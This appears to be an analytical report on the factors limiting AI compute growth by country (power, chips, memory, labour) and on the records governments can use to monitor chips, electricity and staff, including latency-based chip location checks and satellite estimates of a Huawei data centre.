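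Slow grid connections and expensive electricity discourage investment, so the explanations overlap. Europe is short of capital partly because its grids put investors off. Doubts about demand, in turn, discourage grid companies from building. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) models the grids of 33 European countries partly to see what happens to them if AI growth stalls after 2030.

Low investment explains more of Europe's small share than the grid does (moderate confidence), though the grid is the better explanation inside the congested hubs. Britain's reforms will test this. If they free several gigawatts of grid connections by 2028 and AI companies fill them at once, the grid was the limit.

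European developers are also less constrained than Europe's small share of the hardware suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain and Germany now play only a marginal role in AI supercomputing, but notes that companies can use many of these systems remotely, so a developer in Berlin can rent chips in Virginia.

### The Gulf has power and money but needs chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plentiful energy and enough state money to pay for very large data centres. Neither makes advanced chips, and the United States requires a licence to export the best ones to them.

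The Gulf states have announced very large projects. OpenAI and several partners are developing the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which has a planned size of 5 gigawatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The partners said in 2025 that they would build 1 gigawatt first and open 200 megawatts of it in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, said in 2025 that it aimed for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034.

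Figures for installed chips are much smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates. That is roughly 7,000 of the next-generation H100s, which would draw less than 10 megawatts. Other companies also had chips there, so the country's total was higher. The same month, the United States allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each allocation would draw about 70 megawatts.

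A 5-gigawatt campus would need around 2.5 million such chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes US deliberations over letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more a year. At 500,000 a year, filling the campus would take about five years. The officials discussed where the chips would go, who would run them and what obligations would come with them. The Emirates' ability to pay or supply electricity was apparently not the difficulty.

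Chip access was therefore the limit in the Emirates in 2025. That conclusion is fairly firm, but the one for Saudi Arabia is less certain because Humain is newer and more of its capacity is only planned. The limit in either country could change quickly if the United States granted licences faster. The Abu Dhabi campus would then need almost as much power as the roughly 5.6 gigawatts that the Emirates' only nuclear plant can produce, and construction or electricity could become the limit.

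War is another risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026, during the conflict with Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of compute worldwide. But it could slow data centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment in AI, including in other countries.

Announced projects in this region need discounting at least as heavily as requests in a grid connection queue. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031, but says the very large projects may be riskier to carry out.

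### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan, the main makers of HBM and logic dies, earn a great deal from the shortage. Taiwan's exports grew by 62% and South Korea's by 105% in the first two months of 2026, as AI-related trade accelerated, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. But making the parts does not give either country first claim on them. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to order for Nvidia, and a Taiwanese company that wants some has to buy them like any other customer.

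Taiwan's data centres are short of electricity. In 2024 the government said it would stop approving data centres above 5 megawatts in the north, including Taipei. Five megawatts is enough for about 2,500 new AI chips. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and it shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. TSMC alone uses about 8% of the island's electricity. When a chip factory and a data centre compete for the same power, the factory has the stronger claim because its chips supply data centres worldwide. Electricity in the north is fairly clearly what limits AI growth in Taiwan, though developers may have more room in the south.

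This also makes Taiwan's grid unusual, because a long power shortage there could reduce the number of AI chips available to every country, whereas one in Dublin delays some data centres in Ireland.

South Korea has better access to chips than most countries. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 to the government and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. These chips would need about half a gigawatt, which is little for an industrial country of that size. Finding sites for them is harder, because most Korean data centres are near Seoul, while many of the power stations are on the coasts, and new transmission lines meet local opposition. Since June 2024, any new customer of 10 megawatts or more has had to pass an assessment of its effect on the grid. The grid around Seoul is the likely limit (moderate confidence), though it would matter less if companies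 accepted sites in the provinces.

### Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and India

Singapore has the least room for new data centres of the four. It stopped approving them in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of its electricity, and resumed in 2022 with a small allocation. Its 2024 plan offered at least 300 megawatts on top of the existing 1.4 gigawatts. An American developer could use 300 megawatts in a single building. Singapore generates almost all its power from imported gas and has little land for solar farms. Power is clearly its limit, and more money or chips would hardly help.

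Many companies that could not build in Singapore went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, which had land and connected them to the grid quickly. By 2025 the national utility had agreed to supply data centres with about 6 gigawatts, though they were drawing well under 1 gigawatt. Water may turn out to be the limit in Johor, because data centres in hot climates often cool themselves by evaporating it. In late 2025 Johor stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. Closed cooling systems need far less water but usually more electricity.

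Malaysia's access to chips is also less secure than Japan's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting US AI chips in July 2025, presumably to keep its own supply. For now its likely limits are power and water in Johor, though this is tentative because most of the supply agreements have not yet led to working data centres.

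Japan has plenty of capital and can buy AI chips freely, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists it with Britain and Germany as former supercomputing powers that now have only a marginal role in AI. Japan's national grid coordinator, OCCTO, forecast in 2025 that new data centres and chip factories would add about 7 gigawatts to peak demand by 2034. That is less than 5% of the present peak, which looks manageable nationally, but companies want to build around Tokyo and Osaka, where land is expensive and grid connections take years. Electricity is also expensive because Japan imports most of its fuel. Local grid connections are the most likely limit, but weak demand could explain Japan's position equally well, as it could Europe's.

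Unlike Singapore, India has enough land and a large enough power system for big AI sites. Its electricity demand peaked at 250 gigawatts in 2024, so a one-gigawatt site would add only 0.4%. Land is available outside the big cities, though many of the places that attract data centres are short of water. In 2025 the government's AI programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 chips, fewer than a single large American data centre contains. Foreign investors have larger plans. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a site in the port city of Visakhapatnam. Foreign money seems to be making the difference, which suggests that investment was the limit before. This conclusion is tentative because few of the largest sites have opened and local power supply can be unreliable.

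### When money runs out before permission

For many countries the export rules hardly matter, because they cannot afford enough chips to reach them. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, asked whether Brazil or Mexico could train a language model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. They set three ceilings:

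- 50,000 chips, based on a US export rule that the government has since withdrawn
- 10 megawatts, the most that an urban site can usually draw without a high-voltage connection
- $52 million, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican programme for internet access

They then calculated what the training would need with H100s or older A100s, over 90 or 150 days. The most demanding case, with A100s for 90 days, would need about 2,200 chips (4% of the chip ceiling), 1.5 megawatts (15% of the power ceiling) and $33 million (63% of the budget). With H100s, the cost fell to between $8 million and $14 million. Money came closest to being the limit, but every case stayed within budget.

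The real costs would probably be higher. Malagon and colleagues assume that each chip runs at 55% of its theoretical speed. By their formula, about 350 H100s could finish training in 90 days, using 750,000 chip-hours. But DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, a 90-day run needs about 1,300 chips. The study prices an H100 with its supporting equipment at $42,900, so the chips for this run would cost $55 million. That is over budget, even though the run would use less than 3% of the permitted chips.

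Spreading the work over 150 days reduces the number of chips to about 770 and the cost to $33 million, so the study's main recommendation, that poorer countries should accept longer training times, is well supported. Its comparison between Brazil and Mexico is unreliable, because the published totals are almost identical although Brazil's 16% import duty should add as much as $5 million.

At the same prices, the roughly 11,000 H100s that a 10-megawatt connection can run cost $470 million, and the 50,000 allowed under the export ceiling cost $2.1 billion. A government with less than $470 million to spend runs out of money first. Above that it needs a bigger grid connection, and only a buyer with more than $2.1 billion would reach the export ceiling. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are such buyers, but most governments are not, at least while they aim for a useful national model rather than one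 of the most advanced.

### The countries compared

In the table, "imported" under memory means HBM arrives inside finished chips. The column on skilled workers gives only each country's general position, because few countries publish comparable figures.

| Place | Electricity and sites | AI chips | Memory | Skilled workers | Likely limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Scarce in some regions | Best access, but sold out | Sold out | Local shortages possible | Chips and memory in 2026, perhaps electricity from 2028 | Moderate |
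| China | Plentiful overall | Weak domestic chips, few imports | Very scarce | Large engineering workforce | HBM | High |
| Europe as a whole | Varies widely | Open access, few large buyers | Imported | Unclear | Investment | Moderate |
| United Kingdom | Long queue, high prices | Open access | Imported | Unclear | Grid for projects with customers | Moderate |
| Ireland | Very scarce | Open access | Imported | Small workforce | Electricity | High |
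| Netherlands and Frankfurt | Congested grids | Open access | Imported | Unclear | Grid | High locally |
| United Arab Emirates | Plentiful so far | Needs US licences | Imported | Mostly recruited abroad | Chips | Fairly high for 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Plentiful so far | Needs US licences | Imported | Partly recruited abroad | Chips | Low to moderate |
| South Korea | Congested near Seoul | Large orders agreed | Makes most of the world's HBM | Strong in chipmaking | Grid near Seoul | Moderate |
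| Taiwan | Scarce in the north | Makes most logic dies, buys finished chips | Imported for packaging | Strong in chipmaking | Electricity | Fairly high |
| Japan | Slow near Tokyo and Osaka | Open access | Imported | Ageing workforce | Local grid, or demand | Low |
| Singapore | Very little power or land | Available | Imported | Relies on foreign workers | Electricity and land | High |
| Malaysia | Growing fast, water scarce in Johor | Available, under US scrutiny | Imported | Competes with Singapore | Power and water in Johor | Low |
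| India | Large grid, uneven reliability | Available | Imported | Many engineers | Investment | Low |
| Brazil and Mexico | Enough for modest projects | Enough for modest projects | Imported | Unclear | Public money | Moderate |

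## Where is skilled labour the limit?

Shortages of skilled workers delay data centres in parts of the United States, but they probably aren't the main limit on AI growth in any country as a whole. AI depends on three separate workforces. Electricians, pipe fitters and other construction workers build data centres and power grids, and an electrician trains for four or five years. Engineers and technicians run the chip factories, which are mostly in East Asia. A factory can train a technician in months, but it also needs process engineers with years of experience. AI researchers design and train the models. They spend a long time at university, though some do important work soon after leaving.

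### Electricians and builders

US construction needs 349,000 extra workers in 2026, according to the most quoted estimate, which is from the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors (Fortune, 2026). That estimate covers all construction in the country, including houses, roads and hospitals, so it is almost no evidence of whether skilled labour limits AI growth.

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that the United States will need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra tradespeople by 2030 to meet demand from AI, depending on how long the boom lasts. It assumes that each megawatt of data centre takes about 5 person-years of work, including 1,800 hours by electricians, and that each megawatt of new power generation takes another 6 person-years. The higher estimate may be too low, because CSIS cut its forecast from 80 gigawatts to about 50 on the grounds that chips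 rarely run at full power, but electricians have to wire a building for its full load.

These numbers are large for a few counties but small for the country as a whole. If the United States adds 12 gigawatts of data centres in a year, roughly what one research firm expected for 2026, the work would take 21.6 million electrician-hours by CSIS's figure, or about 11,000 people working full time. US electrical contractors employed 1.119 million people in December 2025, according to official data in YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026). The data centres would therefore need about 1% of that workforce, or 3% if the true figure is three times CSIS's.

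Pay has risen far more slowly than memory prices, which also suggests that skilled labour is the less severe shortage. The median US electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, only 1.3% more than a year earlier, according to Amtec's *The State of U.S. Construction Wages* (2026). Construction wages in general rose 4.3% over 2025, against 3.3% across the private sector, according to official figures reported by Construction Citizen. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) found no change in local wages after a county's first large data centre opened, but this is weak evidence about construction workers, most of whom have left by then, and the data end in 2024.

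The biggest sites, however, can draw electricians away from other local employers. The Texas Tribune reports that the Abilene data centre offered electricians double what a local homebuilder's subcontractors could pay, and that one subcontractor lost two lead men and several helpers to it. Developers can easily afford this. A one-gigawatt site needs 1.8 million electrician-hours, and the median wage is about $30 an hour, so doubling it would add around $55 million. An idle month costs such a site about $560 million, so double pay is worth it if it opens the site three days sooner.

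AI developers can thus outbid other builders for electricians, much as chip designers could outbid phone makers for logic dies in 2025. Other builders also have workers to spare. Contractor's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market* reports that factory construction has fallen about 22% in a year. But a homebuilder's electrician can't immediately do a data centre's high-voltage work or final testing, and spending more won't quickly produce specialists who can.

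### Do missing workers delay data centres?

In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 42% of construction firms said that labour shortages had delayed projects, and 29% blamed shortages of electrical equipment. The association represents employers and uses the survey to ask for more public spending on training and more legal routes for foreign workers. The comparison is also biased towards labour, because every building needs workers but few need large transformers. Better evidence comes from the firms working on data centres, which named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty. However, slightly more of the firms surveyed had cut their headcount by at least 5% than had raised it by that much.

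Press reports and companies disagree about whether labour shortages are delaying individual sites. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (December 2025) cited anonymous sources who said that some of these projects had slipped by a year, largely because of labour and material shortages. Oracle denied the report. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports an estimate from satellite images that major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months. Construction executives said the sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, but OpenAI and Oracle said that everything was on schedule.

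Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, are scornful of such estimates. Over six months, their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1%. They blame delays on unrealistic announcements, inexperienced developers, and permits or local opposition, and they don't list labour as a separate cause. (They sell this forecast, so they have a reason to run down free ones.)

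Yet one of their own cases is consistent with a labour shortage. A developer in New Jersey planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in four months and took ten or eleven. Late equipment explains the first two months of delay. The shell then went up quickly, but installing the cooling, wiring and pipework, which requires electricians and pipe fitters, took far longer. An experienced developer would have allowed for this in the schedule, so a labour shortage can lengthen construction everywhere without causing missed deadlines.

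Slow construction, like a late transformer, doesn't delay a site that has to wait even longer for a grid connection, because the developer can start building earlier. If the developer installs gas turbines to avoid that wait, construction becomes the longest step, and slow construction delays the site. Generating power on site also raises the labour needed from 5 to 11 person-years per megawatt, by CSIS's figures. Labour is therefore most likely to be the limit at sites that generate their own power, which developers are counting on to avoid waiting for the grid.

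Labour shortages also slow work on the grid. Deloitte's *Data centers, power companies compete for workforce* finds that data centres and power companies recruit from an overlapping pool of engineers, technicians and line workers. EnergyNow (2026) reports persistent shortages of electricians in Virginia, Georgia and the Carolinas, where both industries are building heavily. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* treats labour as the main danger to the build-out, but PwC advises companies on this kind of problem. Even so, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In the United States, then, labour shortages mostly lengthen delays in construction and power supply, and limit growth by themselves in only a few places.

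Evidence from other countries is thin, and little of it concerns AI. Britain's construction training board forecast in 2025 that the industry would need about 239,000 extra workers over five years, but this figure has the same weakness as the American one. Japan has capped overtime in construction since 2024, so construction labour could become a limit there. China's property slump has left many builders looking for work, and the Gulf states can bring in more builders from abroad.

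### Engineers for chip factories

The best-known labour delay at a chip factory was at TSMC's first plant in Arizona. In 2023 TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025, saying that it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sought visas for about 500 people from Taiwan. Local unions replied that skilled workers were available and that TSMC wanted cheaper ones. The plant began production in late 2024, about three and a half years after building started. TSMC's first factory in Japan took about a year less, but it is smaller and makes much less advanced chips, so labour can't explain the whole difference.

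Forecasts for the chip workforce also come from the industry. The US Semiconductor Industry Association predicted in 2023 that 67,000 of the 115,000 new American chip jobs expected by 2030 might go unfilled. In South Korea, SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to pay staff a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses. These bonuses are large mainly because memory prices are high, so they don't necessarily show that engineers are scarce.

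A shortage of factory space currently limits chip output more than a shortage of staff does. Experienced engineers matter more in China, where CXMT has the production lines but most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it makes is defective. Raising yields takes people who have solved the same problems before, and many of them work for Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC. Taiwan said in March 2025 that it was investigating eleven Chinese companies, including SMIC, for poaching engineers. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking DRAM technology to CXMT.

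### AI researchers

Researchers affect how much a developer gets out of its working compute, but hiring more of them doesn't add any. Their effect on productivity also explains their pay. If one person can make $10 billion worth of computing equipment 1% more productive, that person is worth $100 million, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth that much or more. Such offers show that a handful of people are extremely scarce, but not that laboratories are short of staff in general.

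The most detailed evidence for China is *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which compares technical job postings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba with those at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind on 23 June 2026. The American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese companies for 1.6. The size of this gap depends partly on the method, because Wu and colleagues count campus recruitment as zero years. Their notes are inconsistent about whether postings that state no requirement also count as zero or are excluded. The safer comparison uses only postings that give an explicit figure, which average 5.5 years at the American companies and 3.4 at the Chinese ones.

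Campus recruitment makes up nearly 20% of the Chinese engineering jobs, partly because the government presses universities and employers to find work for graduates. The Chinese jobs are more spread out than the American ones. Beijing appears in 63% of postings that name a place, and 93% name Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou, while San Francisco has about 85% of the American jobs.

The postings also reflect the shortage of chips. DeepSeek is hiring data centre staff in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance wants engineers who can speed up models on Nvidia hardware, and for another job it gives priority to people who know Cambricon chips or Huawei's Ascend chips. Wu and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training a big model. Working with two kinds of chip takes more engineers than working with one, so the chip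 shortage creates some of the demand for engineers.

Job postings don't show how long a job stays empty. Low experience requirements could mean that China has plenty of able graduates or that it has too few experienced workers. Other hiring data support the first explanation. Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reports more AI job seekers than jobs, although Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* (2025) found five search-algorithm jobs for every two candidates. Both articles rely on data from Maimai, a recruitment platform. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). That was enough to build Kimi K3, which attracted more customers than Moonshot had the compute to serve.

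AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research, so a given amount of work needs fewer programmers. It still needs some people, and they limit how fast it goes. If AI did 80% of the work on a project in almost no time, and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the project would go at most five times faster. The remaining work is largely choosing what to try and judging whether the results are right, so experienced researchers become more valuable and junior programmers less so. Because AI systems run on chips, a laboratory that replaces staff with them eases its shortage of people but worsens its shortage of compute.

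### What governments can do with labour

| Measure | Can it single out one developer? | How soon does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Train more electricians | No | Four to five years for full effect |
| Recognise licences from elsewhere | No | Months |
| Grant or refuse work visas | Partly, through the employer | Months, for new arrivals only |
| Raid building sites | One site at a time | A day |
| Bar citizens from working for foreign companies | Yes | Days |
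| Stop researchers from travelling | Yes, by name | Days, but they go on working |

Training is slow because apprentices have to work a fixed number of hours, which Quartz (2026) puts at 10,000 over five years in the American union programme and 8,000 over four years elsewhere. Apprentices are useful well before they qualify, but they need instructors, and CSIS finds that an electrician who earns $80,000–120,000 on data centres might earn $50,000–70,000 teaching. Texas has taken a quicker route by making it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences (Construction Owners, *Texas Data Centers Poach Electricians, Delaying Home Construction*), though this helps Texas at the expense of those states.

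CSIS recommends immigration as the short-term remedy, but the main American visas are poorly suited to this. The H-1B visa normally requires a degree, which rules out most electricians, and the H-2B visa for temporary manual work has a basic limit of 66,000 a year for all industries. In September 2025 the United States began charging employers $100,000 for most new H-1B workers from abroad. That is a minor expense for a company that pays researchers millions but a significant one for a start-up or a university, so the fee protects the leading developers from some of their competition.

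Immigration raids disrupt construction much faster. In September 2025 US agents detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean, at a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many had come to install specialised equipment. Hyundai's chief executive expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months. Immigration enforcement has had a smaller effect across construction as a whole. In the contractors' survey, 71% of firms reported no impact from it over six months, while 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers. Raids give a government little leverage over a developer, because they depend on finding immigration offences, the developer can avoid them by checking its contractors' papers, and they don't affect data centres that are already running.

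The most selective measure so far came in October 2022, when the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, equipment suppliers were pulling American staff out of Chinese factories. The measure worked because China could not immediately replace their skills. It is hard to repeat because Chinese companies have had four years to train or recruit others with those skills.

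China has used travel limits to keep researchers in the country. Press reports in early 2025 said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Such limits can stop a rival from hiring these researchers or learning what they know, but they don't slow DeepSeek, because its researchers still work there. To slow its own developers by restricting labour, a government would have to forbid researchers to work, which would be very hard to defend in court in a democracy.

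## Which inputs can governments monitor?

Governments can work out roughly how much compute a country has, mainly from chip sales and electricity use. They find it much harder to learn who is using it and for what. Most of the useful records exist for other purposes, such as tax, billing or trade statistics, and some arrive too late to be much help when compute doubles every nine months.

| Input | Record | Who holds it | Delay | Main gaps |
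|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Company accounts | Public | 1–2 months after each quarter | Location, most buyers |
| AI chips | Customs data | Customs agencies | 1–2 months for published totals | Chip type, resale within a country |
| Memory | Supply contracts | Memory makers and chip designers | None for the parties, but confidential | Where the finished chip goes |
| Electricity | Meter readings | Utilities | Minutes to a month | Chip type, power generated on site |
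| Electricity | Permits | Local and environmental authorities | Available before the site opens | Whether and when it opens |
| Electricity | EU data centre reports | European Commission | 4–16 months | Number of AI chips, customers |
| Labour | Payroll filings | Tax and labour agencies | Weeks to months | What each person works on |
| Labour | Visa applications | Immigration and labour agencies | Weeks to months | Citizens and permanent residents |

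### Following a chip after the sale

Most estimates of how many AI chips exist start from the quarterly accounts of companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Analysts have to guess the average price, and the accounts identify few buyers. Customers' billing addresses also may not show where the chips go. In the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia said shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Google and Amazon use most of the chips they design in their own data centres, so those chips never appear as sales.

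Customs agencies record what crosses a border, but the usual code for servers covers both AI servers and ordinary ones. Comparing two countries' records can reveal discrepancies, such as the $3 billion gap between Malaysia's and China's figures for server trade. But reselling a chip within a country leaves no customs record. The United States also has no customs record of a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia.

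Export licences fill part of this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They don't need one for sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters, but they must report those sales. The US government therefore knows where the chips were meant to go, but not whether they stayed there.

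### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds.

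A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner can't speed up the reply, so a fast one proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the owner could have delayed it, and a chip that doesn't reply could be broken, unplugged or smuggled. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that this kind of check has already worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

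The Chip Security Act would make the US government require some form of location check on exported AI chips, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that the Act would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of that bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a set of chip bills to the final defence bill. It didn't name the chip bills, but the Chip Security Act was one of three under consideration in November.

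In June, the Act's House sponsor offered a version (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) that would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits at the customer's site, or statements from a US company that keeps control of the chips, instead of requiring chips to answer timed signals. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. It would have a year to bring the rules into force, and at the recent pace the world's compute would grow about 2.5-fold in that time.

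Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these deadlines, some of which were half as long in the 2025 bill. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", when nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a nuclear cheat has to remove something before the inspectors come, while a company that has sold its chips to a smuggler has to get the same chips back, which is harder. The June text is also weaker than the committee's version, which required companies to report chips they could not account for, because it only allows Commerce to ask for such reports.

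The industry has disputed whether the checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the checks were feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

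Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It uses server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

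Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. The new requirement will extend coverage, but buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to install the software, so it will be most useful for spotting chips that disappear from customers who have installed it.

### Memory

Governments could monitor high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by asking only a few companies for information. Three manufacturers sell most of it, under large contracts, to a handful of chip designers. The manufacturers' delivery schedules are an early guide to the world's output of AI chips, because the memory arrives weeks before the finished chips ship.

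Outsiders have less information about memory supply. South Korea publishes its export figures within a day or so of the end of each month, and its memory exports to Taiwan, where TSMC packages most AI chips, are a rough indicator of HBM deliveries. But the supply contracts are confidential. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on stocks and orders during the 2021 chip shortage, TSMC and the Korean memory makers responded but withheld details about individual customers. Chinese suppliers can disclose even less. CXMT, for example, left HBM out of its share prospectus.

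Memory data also can't show which country ends up with the compute, because once TSMC has packaged the HBM with a logic die, governments can trace the memory only by tracking the chip.

### Electricity

Electricity meters give the most up-to-date information about what is running. A utility can read a large customer's demand within minutes, and regulators can ask for the data. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, knew from meter data in June that large customers were using only 4 of the 8.9 gigawatts they had permission to use. But a meter measures the whole building, so it doesn't separate the power used by AI chips from the power used by cooling and ordinary servers.

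Grid connection requests give years of warning, though many are speculative. Permits are more reliable because they describe a particular site. In the United States, developers usually need an air-quality permit for gas turbines and diesel backup generators. The applications are public but can be incomplete. xAI applied for permission to run 15 turbines at its first Memphis data centre, but aerial photographs that an environmental group published in 2025 showed 35.

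Electricity that a developer generates on site doesn't pass through the utility's meter. If more developers build their own power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection, utilities will know less about their electricity use. Gas companies would then have better records, since they meter the fuel.

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year. That is enough power for only about 400 H100s, so the threshold should catch any site that matters for advanced AI. Sites used only for defence are exempt. Operators report data including their installed capacity, electricity and water use, waste heat and use of renewable energy. They don't have to report how many AI chips a site has or who rents them, and the public sees only totals. Reports for each calendar year are due by 15 May of the next, so electricity that a site used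 in January may not show up in the database for 16 months, by which time compute could have more than tripled.

### Payrolls and visas

US employers report their headcount and wages to the tax authorities every quarter, and state agencies collect records of each worker's pay for unemployment insurance. These filings identify the employer but usually not the job. If a contractor moves an electrician from a hospital to a data centre, nothing in the filing changes.

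The US Labor Department publishes the applications that employers must file before they can hire someone on an H-1B visa, including the job title, location and salary. Anyone can see which AI developers are trying to hire foreign workers and roughly what they pay. But an application doesn't mean that someone was hired, and most of the workforce doesn't need a visa.

Labour is the least informative of the four inputs to monitor, because headcount is a poor guide to what a developer can do. Moonshot, for example, has a small staff relative to what it can do.

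### Estimating a Chinese data centre from outside

A government can also estimate the compute at a foreign site without its owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, estimates that in August 2026 a Huawei data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and 170 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling.

The estimate begins with satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the servers can use. It also helps distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. Only two of the site's three zones have enough cooling for AI.

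The images also help show when a building starts operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May they could see moving fans at Building 4 and cars parked outside. With enough images, this method can date an opening to within a couple of months, but Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the site, going back to 2023.

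The step from electricity to compute is less certain. Epoch AI's two figures imply

170,000 kilowatts / 81,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

That is plausible for the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that the researchers think Huawei uses there. A 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents, so it would draw about 1.7 kilowatts, slightly more than the 1.5 kilowatts SemiAnalysis estimated for the same chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix system. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside, and other chips would give very different estimates for the same 170 megawatts.

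| Chips in the building | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 170 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 3.6 | 47,000 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C (Epoch AI's assumption) | 2.1 | 81,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 | 130,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.8 | 210,000 |

The 950DT figure comes from Epoch AI's forecast that a building due to open in early 2028 will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. The newer chip looks worse partly because Epoch AI rates the two chips on different number formats. The table uses 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, and assumes about 2 kilowatts per B300 chip and 2.5 times the speed of an H100.

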